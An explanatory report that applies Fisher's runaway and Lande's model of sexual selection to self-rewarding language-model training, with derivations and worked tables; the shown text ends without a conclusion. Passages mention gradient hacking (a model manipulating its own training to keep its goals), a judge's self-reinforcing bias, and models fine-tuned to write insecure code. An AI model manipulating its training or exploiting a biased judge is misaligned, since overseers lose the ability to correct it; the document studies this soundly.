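# Runaway exaggeration in language models that judge their own outputs

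## How a model trains on its own judgements, and what Fisher proposed about ornaments

In self-judged training, a language model writes answers to prompts, scores them and learns from the scores. Developers repeat this over several rounds. Because the same model does the writing and the scoring, a round that changes how it writes can also change how it scores. The British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher described a similar loop in evolution in the early twentieth century. In many species, females choose males partly by an ornament, such as a long tail, and offspring inherit both the ornament and the taste for it. Fisher argued that the two could drive each other to extremes, a process biologists call Fisherian runaway.

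A trait is a measurable feature that choice acts on, such as tail length in a bird or answer length in a language model. A preference is how strongly the chooser favours more of the trait. The chooser is usually the hen in birds and the judge in training. The judge is whatever scores the answers, which may be a person, a separate model or the model being trained. When the model being trained writes answers, it is called the generator.

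### Training on comparisons

A language model trained only on large amounts of text can continue a document but follows instructions poorly. Developers usually train it next on examples of instructions with good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then on comparisons between answers. For each comparison, the model writes two or more answers to a prompt, a judge picks the best one, and training makes similar answers more likely.

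In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. The reward model is a second network that gives each answer a score. In the usual form, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward model's score and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that scores 2 higher than another has about an 88% chance of being preferred. Developers then freeze the reward model and use reinforcement learning to train the generator to produce answers with high scores.

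Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. It works straight from pairs, each with a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l to the same prompt x, and adjusts the generator to lower this quantity:

−log σ( β [ log(π(w|x)/π₀(w|x)) − log(π(l|x)/π₀(l|x)) ] )

Here π is the probability the generator gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability under a copy frozen before training. The bracket grows as the generator moves probability towards w and away from l, compared with the copy. The constant β sets how much a given move counts, so a small β lets the generator drift further from the copy.

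The formula has no term for why an answer was preferred. If the preferred answers are on average longer than the rejected ones, DPO will tend to make the generator's answers longer, even if the judge was rewarding thoroughness and the thorough answers just happened to be longer. Training a language model this way selects for a trait through the average difference in that trait between preferred and rejected answers.

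Developers can use a language model as the judge instead of a person. They put a question, an answer and a marking scheme into the model's prompt and ask for a score, a technique called LLM-as-a-judge. This alone does not make the training self-judged. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model supplies the feedback, but the developers use that feedback to train a separate reward model, which they then hold fixed.

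### The self-rewarding procedure

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University argued that the standard methods have two limits. The amount and quality of human comparisons restrict what the generator can learn, and a frozen reward model cannot improve while the generator does. They instead had the model judge its own outputs during training.

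The researchers began with Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on two small sets of seed data. One held 3,200 instructions with answers written by people, from a public collection called Open Assistant. The other held 1,630 worked examples of judging. Open Assistant includes human rankings of several answers to the same prompt but no written verdicts. To create the verdicts, the researchers had a version of the model fine-tuned only on the instruction data write a justification and a score for each answer. They kept the verdicts whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had, and discarded some of the examples that scored 4, because that was the most common score. Fine-tuning on both sets produced a model called M1, and the training after that used no further human rankings.

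Each round then runs as follows.

1. A separate model that never changes, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts in the style of the seed instructions.
2. The model in training writes four candidate answers to each prompt, with some randomness in the sampling so that they differ.
3. The same model scores each answer out of five. Its marking scheme adds up points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and asks for a brief justification before the total. Scores vary from one attempt to the next, so the model marks each answer three times and the researchers take the average.
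4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a pair. The researchers discard the pair if the two scores are equal.
5. DPO on these pairs, with β at 0.1, produces the next model, which takes over both the writing and the judging.

M1 produced 3,964 pairs, and training on them turned it into M2. M2 produced 6,942 pairs, and training on those turned it into M3. The experiment ended before M3 selected any training data, so the model judging the training data changed only once, which makes a feedback loop hard to detect. The second set of pairs was also larger, so a larger change in the second round might come simply from the extra data.

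An outside judge also influenced which version of the model went forward. During each run of DPO, the researchers saved a copy of the model every 200 steps and used Claude 2, an Anthropic model, to compare each copy's answers with those of the previous one and so decide when to stop.

The judge's preference can change only through the weights it shares with the writer, because the marking scheme stays the same and the training pairs contain no examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this could improve the judge, since judging is itself a matter of following instructions, and a model that gets better at following instructions should also judge better. They call the result "a kind of virtuous circle". The shared weights could also carry a bias. A model that has learned to write long answers may start to give such answers higher marks, and its next set of pairs would then favour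 length more strongly than the last. This may not happen, because writing in a certain style and rewarding that style are different tasks, and practice at one may not change the other. The coupling between the trait and the preference is how far the preference shifts for each unit of change in the trait, and only measurement can show whether it is positive, zero or negative.

With a fixed judge, the coupling is zero by construction. Xu and colleagues had already used repeated rounds of DPO in 2023, but with an external reward model that stayed the same throughout. Such a judge would give the same answer the same score in the first round and the tenth. The trait can still grow in every round. If the reward model slightly favours long answers, the generator's answers will keep getting longer until extra length stops raising the score or something else counteracts it. Rising length is therefore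 weak evidence that the judge has changed.

### Fisher's argument

Darwin argued in 1871 that many male ornaments evolved through female choice. He gave plenty of evidence that females choose, but Jones and Ratterman (2009) point out in *Mate Choice and Sexual Selection* that he never gave a convincing reason why they should, and that he left the impression that animals would need something like a human sense of beauty. Fisher proposed that females' preferences also evolve. Kuijper, Pen and Weissing (2012), in *A Guide to Sexual Selection Theory*, trace this idea to a paper Fisher published in 1915. The better-known version is in his 1930 book, *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*.

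Suppose that cocks with slightly longer tails happen to fly slightly better. A hen that prefers longer tails has chicks that survive a little better than average, so at this stage the preference is useful and spreads.

Once enough hens prefer long tails, long-tailed cocks gain a second advantage because they get more matings. Kuijper and colleagues also credit Fisher with the condition that the preference must be common enough at the start. Suppose a tail is long enough to be a burden, so that a rare long-tailed cock has four-fifths of a plain cock's chance of living to breed. A choosy hen is three times as likely to take him as any given plain cock, and the other hens mate at random. If a fraction p of hens are choosy, his expected matings relative to a plain cock's are 0.8 × (1 + 2p). This exceeds 1 only if more than one hen in eight is choosy, and below that level the long tail dies out.

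When a hen that prefers long tails mates with a long-tailed cock, chicks of either sex can inherit the genes for both the tail and the preference, though only sons grow the tail and only daughters show the preference. Across the population, the two sets of genes therefore occur together more often than they would by chance. Kuijper and colleagues note that the genes need not sit on the same chromosome for this to happen. When long-tailed sons win extra matings, they also spread the genes for the preference. Selection on the preference is indirect, because the hen's only benefit from her choice is sons who also attract more mates.

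Veller, Muralidhar and Haig (2020), in *On the logic of Fisherian sexual selection*, describe the same step at the level of a single gene. Hens with a gene for choosing long-tailed cocks mate with males that are more likely than average to carry that gene too, so the gene helps copies of itself to spread. The preference gene and the gene for long tails are linked partly through parentage, since long-tailed cocks come disproportionately from a choosy mother and a long-tailed father. The rest of the link builds up over generations, as the reshuffling of genes between paired chromosomes brings the two genes onto the same one.

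From this point the preference and the trait strengthen each other. *Fisher's lost model of runaway sexual selection* (Henshaw and Jones, 2020) summarises Fisher's argument that selection for the trait turns into selection for a stronger preference. A stronger preference then brings long-tailed cocks still more matings. The tail can keep growing past the best length for flying, as long as a cock gains more in matings than he loses in survival. Fisher reasoned that without any check the speed of growth would be proportional to the growth already achieved. If z is the average size of the trait, measured from where its development began, then dz/dt = rz for some constant r. The solution, z = z₀e^(rt), is exponential growth. The ornament can be almost anything that females can notice.

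Fisher expected checks on this process to appear soon. The simplest is that long-tailed cocks die so often that the loss cancels their advantage in matings. Tails and the hens' preference for them then stop growing. The other is that if ornaments kill enough males before the breeding season, the survivors face little competition for mates, so being preferred no longer gives them an advantage. Both checks act through the males, not through any disadvantage to the hen from being choosy. Jones and Ratterman list such disadvantages among the matters on which biologists still need far more data.

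Fisher also thought the standstill would last much longer than the burst of growth before it, so most living species would show only the end state. This makes the theory hard to test by looking at birds, because finding that a tail has stopped growing doesn't rule out a past runaway and barely supports one.

For decades most biologists were sceptical of Fisher's argument, which drew large conclusions from indirect effects and statistical associations. Kuijper and colleagues attribute the doubts to its lack of a sound quantitative basis. Fisher had his own mathematical model, but Henshaw and Jones found inconsistencies in it that made his quantitative conclusions inaccurate. Their corrected version did produce a runaway. In the early 1980s, Russell Lande and Mark Kirkpatrick gave the argument a sounder basis by building mathematical models in which the process worked. Lande's model gave an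 exact condition for whether trait and preference run away or settle.

### Exaggeration and runaway

Exaggeration is the growth of a trait past the level that serves its purpose, whatever the cause. Runaway is exaggeration that speeds up because the trait and the preference for it each increase the other. *Runaway Sexual Selection Without Genetic Correlations* also uses "runaway" only for the exponential change that occurs while ornament and preference evolve together.

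A constant preference and a strengthening one can have similar effects at first and very different effects later, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that under a constant preference a tail grows by 1 millimetre per generation, gaining 20 millimetres over twenty generations. Now suppose that the preference strengthens by a tenth of its original strength for every millimetre gained, and that each generation's growth is proportional to the preference. Each gain is then 10% larger than the one before, and the total after twenty generations is about 57 millimetres. After two generations, though, the totals are 2 and 2.1 millimetres, a difference that an experiment with only two or three rounds of training could easily miss.

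To say that self-judged training produces a runaway is therefore to make more than one claim, and the claims need separate tests.

- **The trait grows.** Researchers can check this by giving the generator from each round the same prompts and measuring its answers.
- **The preference grows with it.** Here the judge from each round has to score one unchanging set of answers, so that a shift in the scores cannot come from a shift in the answers. A parallel run with the judge frozen at M1 would then show how much of the trait's growth depends on the judge having moved.
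- **The growth serves no purpose.** This calls for some outside standard of quality, such as whether the people who asked the questions are better off with the longer answers.

A runaway occurs only when the trait and the preference for it grow together, because the feedback between them is what speeds up the growth. Any fixed judge with a consistent bias would make the trait grow without a change in preference. If the preference strengthens but the trait doesn't change, the feedback loop is incomplete.

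Fisher's mechanism does not require the ornament to be useless. In his account the early growth benefits the birds, and the loop works the same way on both sides of the best length, which is why it can overshoot. Biologists also have models in which an elaborate ornament reliably indicates a healthy male, so choosy females have healthier young. Jones and Ratterman judge that these models have better empirical support than Fisher's. A genetic link between trait and preference could arise in those cases too, as *Darwin Versus Wallace* notes, so evidence of this coupling does not show that the trait is useless. Similarly, proof that a model's longer answers are no better would establish exaggeration but not coupling, because a fixed judge could have caused it.

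## Lande's model of when trait and preference run away

Fisher's argument does not settle how strong the link between trait and preference has to be for the two to run away. A weak link might lengthen the tail only a little before the burden of growing it stops the process. Lande (1981) worked out the threshold while studying how new species form. He treated tail length and preference as quantities that vary smoothly, as height does in people, because many genes each contribute a little. In his model, the two can run away even while natural selection pulls the tail back towards the best length for survival.

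### The equations

The model follows two averages, z for the trait in males and y for the preference in females. Every hen finds a mate, gets no help from him, and raises the same number of chicks whichever cock she picks. Selection therefore does not act directly on the preference, which changes only because its genes are inherited along with the genes for the trait.

Selection on the trait, S, is the net push on tail length:

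S = b·y − c·(z − θ)

θ is the optimum, the tail length at which cocks survive best. The strength of choice, b, is the push on the trait from each unit of preference. The parameter c is how strongly predation and other hazards push the tail back towards θ, in proportion to its distance from θ. Choice is relative in this version, so hens with a positive preference favour tails longer than the current average. If the average preference is zero, S returns the tail to θ.

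The response to this push depends on how much of the variation is heritable. G is the genetic variance of the trait, the average squared difference between a bird's inherited value for tail length and the population mean. If G is zero, all cocks carry equivalent genes for tail length, so choosing the longest tails changes nothing in the next generation. B is the genetic covariance of trait and preference. It is positive when genes for longer tails tend to occur in the same birds as genes for a stronger preference.

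Mead and Arnold, in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, describe how a biologist could estimate both. The biologist lets each of several cocks mate in the way usual for the population, then averages the tails of his sons and the preferences of his daughters. Each father is a point on a graph, with his sons' average on the horizontal axis and his daughters' average on the vertical axis. The slope of the best-fitting straight line through the points is B/G, the coupling in the genetic model.

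The changes from one generation to the next are

Δz = ½GS

Δy = ½BS

The ½ appears because selection acts only on the fathers, who supply half of each chick's genes. Dividing one equation by the other gives Δy/Δz = B/G, so the preference changes by B/G units for every unit of change in the tail.

### The line of equilibria and the condition for runaway

Trait and preference stop changing when S is zero, which happens when

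z = θ + (b/c)·y

Each level of preference has a tail length at which the mating advantage of a longer tail balances its harm to survival. These points form the line of equilibria. A population on the line stays where it is, apart from chance drift along it.

Now suppose that a population lies off the line and S is positive. The tail grows by ½GS, which raises the cost and takes ½cGS off the push. The preference grows by ½BS, which adds ½bBS to it. The push therefore changes by

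ΔS = b·Δy − c·Δz = ½(bB − cG)·S

If cG is larger than bB, each generation's push is weaker than the last and the population settles on the line. If bB is larger, the push grows by a constant percentage per generation, and the changes in tail and preference grow with it. This is the exponential growth Fisher had reasoned his way to, and it needs

bB > cG, or equivalently B/G > c/b

The condition also follows from the balancing tail length, θ + (b/c)·y. Each unit of tail growth raises the preference y by B/G, which raises the balancing length by (b/c)·(B/G). If that product is below one, the tail catches up with the balancing length, but if it is above one, the balancing length increases faster than the tail and the gap between them widens.

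This example uses G = 1, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1, so c/b is 0.5. Each generation, S changes by a fraction equal to half of bB − cG. With B = 0.4, bB is 0.08 and cG is 0.10, so S shrinks by 1% a generation. With B = 0.6, bB is 0.12, so S grows by 1% a generation. The table shows the average tail length above the optimum in these two cases and in a third with B = 0, where the preference never changes. In each case the population starts at the optimum with a preference of 1.

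| Generations | B = 0 | B = 0.4 | B = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 6.3 | 17.0 |
| 200 | 2.00 | 8.7 | 63.2 |
| Final value | 2 | 10 | none |

The middle column shows exaggeration without runaway. With a coupling of 0.4, the tail ends up five times as far past the optimum as it would with a constant preference, but its growth slows throughout. After three generations, tail lengths in the three populations are almost the same.

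Tail and preference can also shrink together. If tail length in a population on an unstable line increases by chance without a matching increase in preference, S becomes negative, and both then shrink at increasing speed. Mead and Arnold compare a population on an unstable line to a ball on a ridge, and one on a stable line to a ball in a valley.

Nothing in these equations ends a runaway. The model already includes a disadvantage that grows in proportion to the tail, but when bB exceeds cG the pull of choice grows faster, so the deaths of long-tailed cocks don't stop the runaway as Fisher expected. Something the model leaves out must end it. The disadvantage of a long tail might grow more steeply than in proportion to its length, or being choosy might harm hens. Models in which choosing does hens no harm, including Lande and Arnold's (1985) model of how preferences and sex differences evolve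 together, have a line of equilibria. Adding a harm from choosing usually reduces the line to a single point.

The same kind of inequality appears in a model without female choice. In *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition*, Moore, McGlothlin and Wolf (2021) modelled males that compare a rival's signal, such as horns or claws, with their own before deciding how hard to fight. Body size takes the place of the preference. Bigger rivals do more damage, so as bodies grow, a signal that makes rivals back off becomes more valuable. If genes for a large signal also make for a large body, selection on the signal enlarges bodies too. With the values in Moore and colleagues' example, the traits run away only if the covariance between signal and size exceeds 0.625. They settled at a covariance of 0.4 and ran away at 0.8.

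### Where the covariance comes from

Lande's condition takes the covariance B as given. As Fisher argued, this covariance arises because choosy mothers mate with ornamented fathers. Veller and colleagues interpret this as a preference gene favouring copies of itself, and compare it with the "greenbeard" gene that the biologist Richard Dawkins imagined in 1976. Such a gene would give its carriers a green beard, which corresponds to the long tail in Fisher's process, and make them help anyone else who had one.

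Veller and colleagues tested how much the spread of the preference depends on tail and preference genes slowly building up together on the same inherited set of chromosomes. In a computer simulation, they erased that part of the association in every generation, leaving only the link through parentage, which a single generation of choosy mating creates. The preference still spread, though more slowly. For genes on different chromosomes, the two parts of the association contributed about equally.

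Their simulation extended Mark Kirkpatrick's 1982 model, in which one gene decides whether a cock has the ornament and another decides whether a hen is choosy. Suppose the ornament lowers a cock's survival by a fraction s, and a choosy hen who meets one ornamented cock and one plain cock is 1 + α times as likely to mate with the ornamented one. If p is the fraction of hens that are choosy, the ornament spreads when pα exceeds roughly s/(1 − s). With s = 0.2 and α = 2, the threshold is one hen in eight, as in the earlier example.

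Kirkpatrick's model has the advantage that the matings themselves create the link between the genes, so nobody has to assume a value for B. But Mead and Arnold point out that a two-gene model cannot produce a runaway trait. A cock either has the ornament or lacks it, and once all cocks have it, hens have nothing to choose between and the preference stops spreading. Mutation can prolong the process by continually producing some plain cocks. In Lande's model, hens can always prefer a longer tail, because he assumed that new mutations replace the variation that selection removes, keeping G and B constant.

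That assumption matters because, if choice creates the covariance, B should depend on how choosy the hens are, and a modeller cannot set it freely. Xu, Lerch and Servedio (2023), in *The Fisher process of sexual selection with the coevolution of preference strength*, calculated that B should reach about ½bGH when each hen prefers a particular tail length rather than a longer tail than average. Here H is the genetic variance of the preference.

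With this kind of preference, which biologists call absolute, y is the tail length that the average hen likes best. The pull of choice becomes b·(y − z), which fades as tails approach that length. Repeating the derivation with this term gives a stricter condition:

bB > (b + c)G

Substituting ½bGH for B and dividing both sides by bG gives ½bH > 1 + c/b. The right-hand side is at least 1, and bH is well below 1 when choice is weak, so the inequality fails. Xu and colleagues accordingly found that the line of equilibria is always stable under weak selection if B is free to evolve and choosiness stays constant. In Lande's version, where B can take any value, the same line may be unstable.

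The result applies only to hens with a favourite tail length and to tails with an intermediate optimum. Runaways occurred from some starting points when Xu and colleagues let natural selection push the trait in one direction at every length and let choosiness evolve too. Still, the result means that a modeller who picks a large B has assumed much of what is necessary for a runaway.

### A route that needs no genetic covariance

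Hens may also adjust their preference to the males around them. In *Runaway Sexual Selection Without Genetic Correlations*, Nathan Bailey and Allen Moore added this possibility to Lande's framework by letting a female's preference depend partly on her genes and partly on the trait of the males she meets. The coefficient Ψ (psi) is the shift in her preference for each one-unit increase in those males' trait. If Ψ is 0.3, hens that live among cocks with tails 10 millimetres longer come to prefer tails 3 millimetres longer.

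When selection lengthens the average tail by ½GS, exposure now shifts the preference by Ψ times that amount, on top of the inherited change. The equation for the preference becomes

Δy = ½(B + ΨG)·S

and runaway needs

B/G + Ψ > c/b

If B is zero, a runaway can still occur if Ψ exceeds c/b, which is 0.5 in the worked example. Exposure can also destabilize an otherwise stable population. With B = 0.4, any Ψ above 0.1 is enough. Exposure doesn't move the line of equilibria, because it doesn't affect the balance between choice and cost.

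Exposure could also help start the process. At first there is no covariance, and long-tailed cocks have no mating advantage. But if slightly longer tails improve survival, they become more common, and with a positive Ψ the preference rises with them immediately. A covariance can then build up as the hens begin to choose.

Bailey and Moore's main example is the field cricket *Teleogryllus oceanicus*. In some populations, many males carry a mutation that stops them from singing, so the song a female hears while growing up depends on the genes of nearby males. Females that have heard more attractive songs become choosier, which corresponds to a positive Ψ. Estimates of Ψ range from about −0.6 to 0.4 across populations of this cricket. A value of 0.4 could drive a runaway by itself only where c/b is below 0.4. Negative values work against runaway because females become less choosy as the trait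 grows, so runaway then requires a larger genetic covariance.

### How often the condition holds

Mead and Arnold reviewed twenty later models that use Lande's framework and found that runaway was possible in every scenario they covered, including those where the ornament indicates a healthy male. But they think stable outcomes may be the most common in nature, because these need less extreme genetic values. The reason is easier to see with the genetic correlation r = B/√(GH), which cannot exceed 1. The coupling B/G equals r·√(H/G). If trait and preference have the same genetic variance, the coupling is r, so a correlation of 0.1 produces a runaway only if b is more than ten times c.

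*The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating* (Roff and Fairbairn, 2014) tested how large the correlation becomes and whether Lande's condition correctly predicts runaway. Roff and Fairbairn simulated populations of 10,000 animals, with 100 genes for the trait and another 100 for the preference, usually for 10,000 generations. Lande had assumed that a female can choose among all the males in the population, but in the twenty species for which Roff and Fairbairn found data, a typical female inspects about three. They therefore let females inspect at most 5, 20 or 100 males. In each generation from the hundredth on, they put the population's current genetic values into Lande's condition and compared the prediction with what the trait did.

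When females had absolute preferences, the condition predicted no runaway in any run, and none occurred. With relative preferences and no natural selection against the trait, it predicted runaway in every run, and the trait moved by an average of 167 standard deviations. The condition failed when relative preferences were combined with natural selection against the trait. When females could inspect only 5 males, it wrongly predicted runaway in the populations with the choosiest females. When they could inspect 20 or 100, it predicted runaway in at most 15% of the combinations of settings, but runaway occurred in every combination.

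These were probably not runaways in which trait and preference drove each other. In the runs with a cost, the trait moved by 6.6 standard deviations, but the average preference moved by only half a standard deviation. Females kept preferring traits roughly the same margin above the average, and the average kept rising. In the runs without a cost, the genetic correlation never exceeded 0.02. A constant relative preference is enough to make a cost-free trait grow forever, even when B is zero, because S then equals b·y and never falls.

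With a cost, the trait should eventually stop changing at θ + (b/c)·y if the preference is constant, but that point may be very far from θ. Roff and Fairbairn stopped these runs when fewer than 1% of males survived, and they accept that an infinitely large population might have reached an equilibrium. They see the extinctions as a probable flaw in the model, since real females would lose more and more by waiting for the males they preferred as those males became rare.

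The simulated correlations were mostly small. With absolute preferences, 87% to 99% of the combinations gave a correlation below 0.2, depending on how the females searched. Correlations close to 1 appeared only when very choosy females could inspect up to 100 males and the preference varied much more than the trait. Roff and Fairbairn conclude that trait and preference will rarely evolve together quickly in nature. The most likely exceptions are species whose males gather in groups to display, where a female can compare many of them.

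Studies of real animals disagree about how common the genetic correlation between trait and preference is. In 2000 Troy Day wrote that there was evidence of a positive correlation in many species. *The dilemma of Fisherian sexual selection* (2014), a meta-analysis, describes the correlation as rare and weak overall, and suggests that processes like Fisher's may sometimes work without it. *Fisher's sons' effect in sexual selection* (2016) attributes the repeated failure to find a correlation to low statistical power. The correlations reported for the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* in *Genotype-by-Environment Interactions for Female Mate Choice of Male Cuticular Hydrocarbons* would fit that explanation, since they were consistently positive but none was statistically significant.

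Roff and Fairbairn found only four estimates from studies that measured trait and preference on the same scale. The highest was 0.51 (standard error 0.17), in the Texas ground cricket. The wax moth had 0.16 (standard error 0.07), and two studies of the collared flycatcher gave 0.29 (standard error 0.32) and 0.02 (standard error 0.17). The cricket's value looks high enough to matter, but the flycatcher's could be zero or negative.

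Whether runaway occurs depends on the two variances and the ratio of c to b, as well as on the correlation. Female collared flycatchers choose mates partly by the patch on the male's forehead, and one estimate for this species puts H at only 0.11 times G. Even with the higher correlation of 0.29, the coupling is then 0.29 × √0.11, or about 0.1, so runaway would need b to be more than ten times c. The true coupling may be larger, because the estimate of H used the patch size of each female's actual mate as her preference, and a female who has seen only a few males may have had to settle for a poor match.

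Selection experiments can test a different part of the model, the equation for the trait. Roff (2025), in *The evolution of preferred male traits, female preference and the G matrix*, mated females either to males they preferred or to males picked at random. Females strongly preferred males that spent more time calling, so calling time should have increased in the lines where females got the males they preferred. It did not change, but song volume, chirp rate and other features did. Lande's basic equations follow a single trait, but the parts of a song may share genes, so selection on one part can change another or limit its change.

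As of 2014, Roff and Fairbairn knew of no study that had tried to measure all the key quantities in a single species. Biologists therefore had no direct test of whether bB exceeds cG in any natural population.

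## Applying the model to self-judged training

Researchers who train a language model can save a copy after every round, sample thousands of answers from it and have it score any text they choose. The quantities in Lande's condition should therefore be much easier to measure in a language model than in a flycatcher, if each has a counterpart in training. The counterparts proposed below are this report's own, not a published result.

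### What takes the place of G, b, c and the coupling

Here z is the average of some feature of the generator's answers, such as length, and y could be the extra points the judge gives for another hundred words when two answers are otherwise equal.

G, the genetic variance of the trait, corresponds to the variety among the answers the generator samples for one prompt. If all four candidates are 200 words long, no judge can select for length.

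*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives an exact equation linking the variety among a model's answers to how much one training update changes the average of a feature. The change equals the covariance between the amount of the feature in an answer and the factor by which the update multiplies that answer's probability. George Price published the same equation for natural selection in 1970.

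Suppose a generator gives a 100-word answer and a 300-word answer equally often, and a round of training shifts their chances to 40% and 60%. The chances are multiplied by factors of 0.8 and 1.2, and the average length rises by 20 words, from 200 to 220. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, rewrites the covariance between factor and length as the variance in length multiplied by a slope. Here the variance is 10,000 and the slope is 0.002 per word, so their product is also 20 words. The variance takes the place of G, and the slope reflects the push S. Lande's ½ disappears because each model has only one parent.

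Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, which they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. By the end of training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in one of three runs when 50% of the training suggestions were right, and in two of three runs at 75% and at 90%. At 10% and 25%, wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end. In every condition, the summed covariances matched the measured change to within 0.016, averaged over the runs. The rule for awarding the reward never changed, so this was growth under a fixed judge.

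The Price equation can describe an update only after it has happened, because computing the covariance requires the updated model. Soubki and colleagues also point this out, and note that a forecast needs further assumptions about how training will develop. Lande's model supplies one such assumption, a rule for how the push changes from round to round.

In that rule, b is how strongly each unit of the judge's preference pushes on the trait. If the candidates differ greatly in accuracy and the judge favours accuracy, its preference for length rarely decides which answer wins, so b is small. The term c represents any pull on the trait back towards a useful level θ, such as a length penalty.

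DPO's comparison with a frozen copy of the model does not necessarily pull answers back to their original length. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of self-judged training in which the copy is the model from the previous round. The copy limits how far the generator moves in one round, but it is replaced every round, so nothing pulls the answers back to their original length.

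The coupling k is how much the judge's preference shifts when the generator's average shifts by one unit. It corresponds to B/G in Lande's model, but Ψ is a closer match because it doesn't require a link between genes. *Runaway Sexual Selection Without Genetic Correlations* uses Ψ as the coefficient for hens that adjust their preference to the males they meet.

### Three regimes

If g is the response rate, meaning how far one round moves the trait for each unit of push, trait and preference change by

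Δz = gS

Δy = kΔz = kgS

The response rate rises with the variety of the sampled answers and with the force of the training step. A smaller β in DPO, for example, raises it. Since S = b·y − c·(z − θ), as in Lande's model, the push changes by

ΔS = b·Δy − c·Δz = g(bk − c)·S

Each round therefore multiplies the push by

1 + g(bk − c)

With g = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0.1, this factor is 0.90 for a coupling of 0, 0.95 for a coupling of 0.1 and 1.05 for a coupling of 0.3. It equals 1 when k = c/b, or 0.2. The table shows how far the trait rises above its useful level in these three cases and in a fourth with neither coupling nor cost. Training starts at the useful level with a preference of 1, so the first push is 0.5.

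| | k = 0 | k = 0.1 | k = 0, no cost | k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor per round | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| After 3 rounds | 1.36 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.58 |
| After 10 rounds | 3.3 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| After 50 rounds | 5.0 | 9.2 | 25 | 105 |
| Final value | 5 | 10 | none | none |

With a factor below one, the trait settles. A coupling of 0.1 doubles the final exaggeration, but it still levels off. With a factor of exactly one, the trait grows by the same amount every round. That could happen if bk equalled c by chance, but the more likely cause is a fixed judge with a consistent bias and nothing to pull the trait back. The trait runs away only if the factor is above one.

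If nothing pulls the trait back, c and the threshold c/b are both zero, and any positive coupling k puts the factor above one. A small k would then slow the runaway but not prevent it. With k = 0.01 and the other values unchanged, the push would grow by 0.5% a round and take about 139 rounds to double.

These results assume a judge that always favours more of the feature than the current average. If the judge instead has a favourite length y, the pull of choice is b·(y − z) and the factor becomes 1 + g(bk − b − c). Runaway then requires k to exceed 1 + c/b, which is 1.2 in the example. When answers lengthen by 100 words, the judge's favourite length would have to rise by more than 120. A judge that only partly adapts to the generator's style would fall well short of that.

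### A dispute over the positive feedback

Kidd's *Is Fisherian Runaway Gradient Hacking?* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, compares Fisher's process with gradient hacking, a hypothetical process in which a model manipulates its own training to preserve its goals. Kidd concluded that runaway differs from gradient hacking because no agent directs it, but suggested that ecological models of runaway might be adapted for machine learning. In the discussion that followed, one reader could not see how Fisher's process produces the positive feedback that runaway needs.

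The commenter imagined a trait X whose best value for survival is 0, in a population where females favour males at 0.5. A female who wants attractive sons should choose a male at 0.5, because the next generation of females will like that value. But sons closer to 0 survive better, so her best choice is slightly below 0.5. These choices pull the preference back towards 0, which is negative feedback.

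A participant in the thread replied with two ways runaway could still occur. Males that survive with a high X might be fitter in other respects, so females would still benefit from choosing them. Or selection for a higher X might gain so much momentum that females keep favouring it for several generations after it has become a net burden. The participant conceded that this second effect would be temporary. The commenter accepted that females could overshoot if a population started far below the best value, but expected selection to stop them from favouring a higher X after that.

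Lande's model provides a different answer to the objection. The hens' preference rises through its genetic link with long tails, without the hens working out which mate would be best, and the preference doesn't reduce their fitness. Trait and preference both stop changing as soon as S reaches zero, so the process has no momentum. With a relative preference, the hens favour longer tails than average whatever the average is, so there is also no fixed target such as 0.5.

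The objection is stronger for hens that prefer a particular value of the trait, as the females in the commenter's example do. For such hens, the condition for runaway is stricter and is not met when selection is weak, as Xu, Lerch and Servedio found. Simulations do show the feedback when neither the trait nor the preference reduces fitness. In *Evolution of female multiple mating*, preference and display consistently rose together in repeated runs until they reached a numerical limit in the program. But the commenter had assumed some loss of fitness, so those runs don't settle the dispute.

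In self-judged training, the objection depends on whether anything corrects a judge's bad preferences. Natural selection could act against a hen's preference if it left her with fewer surviving chicks. Yuan and colleagues' training pairs contained no examples of judging, so nothing directly penalised a judge for overvaluing length.

### The breeder's equation in judging loops

Animal breeders have long predicted the effect of selection with the breeder's equation, which multiplies heritability by the difference between the average of the animals chosen for breeding and the average of the whole herd. Heritability is the share of that difference that offspring inherit. If the chosen cows give 10 litres more milk than the herd average and the heritability is 0.3, their daughters should give about 3 litres more than the herd average.

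A five-week research project published in July 2026 applied the equation to loops in which a judge chooses a model's training data. The researcher fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to have a measurable trait. Some models learned to prefer riskier gambles, measured by the share of their answers that chose the riskier option. Others learned to write insecure code. The frozen original model scored how insecure their coding habits were, from 0 to 1, based on their answers to three questions about those habits.

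In each round, the model wrote six candidate answers to every prompt. The judge compared each candidate with an alternative answer and kept the two it preferred. The model then trained on the kept answers by ordinary fine-tuning rather than DPO, and the researcher measured the trait again on separate prompts. The judge and the source of the candidates varied between experiments.

The product of two measurements, spread and agreement, predicted how far the average trait score of the answers the judge kept would be from the average of all six candidates. Spread is the standard deviation of the trait among the six, and agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the trait. With a spread of 0.4 and an agreement of 0.5, the kept answers should average 0.2 higher than the full set.

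The product of spread and agreement needs no extra constant because the judge kept two of every six answers. If scores follow a bell curve, the best two of six average 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, which is close to one. Over 367 rounds, the product accounted for 80% of the variation in the difference between kept answers and candidates.

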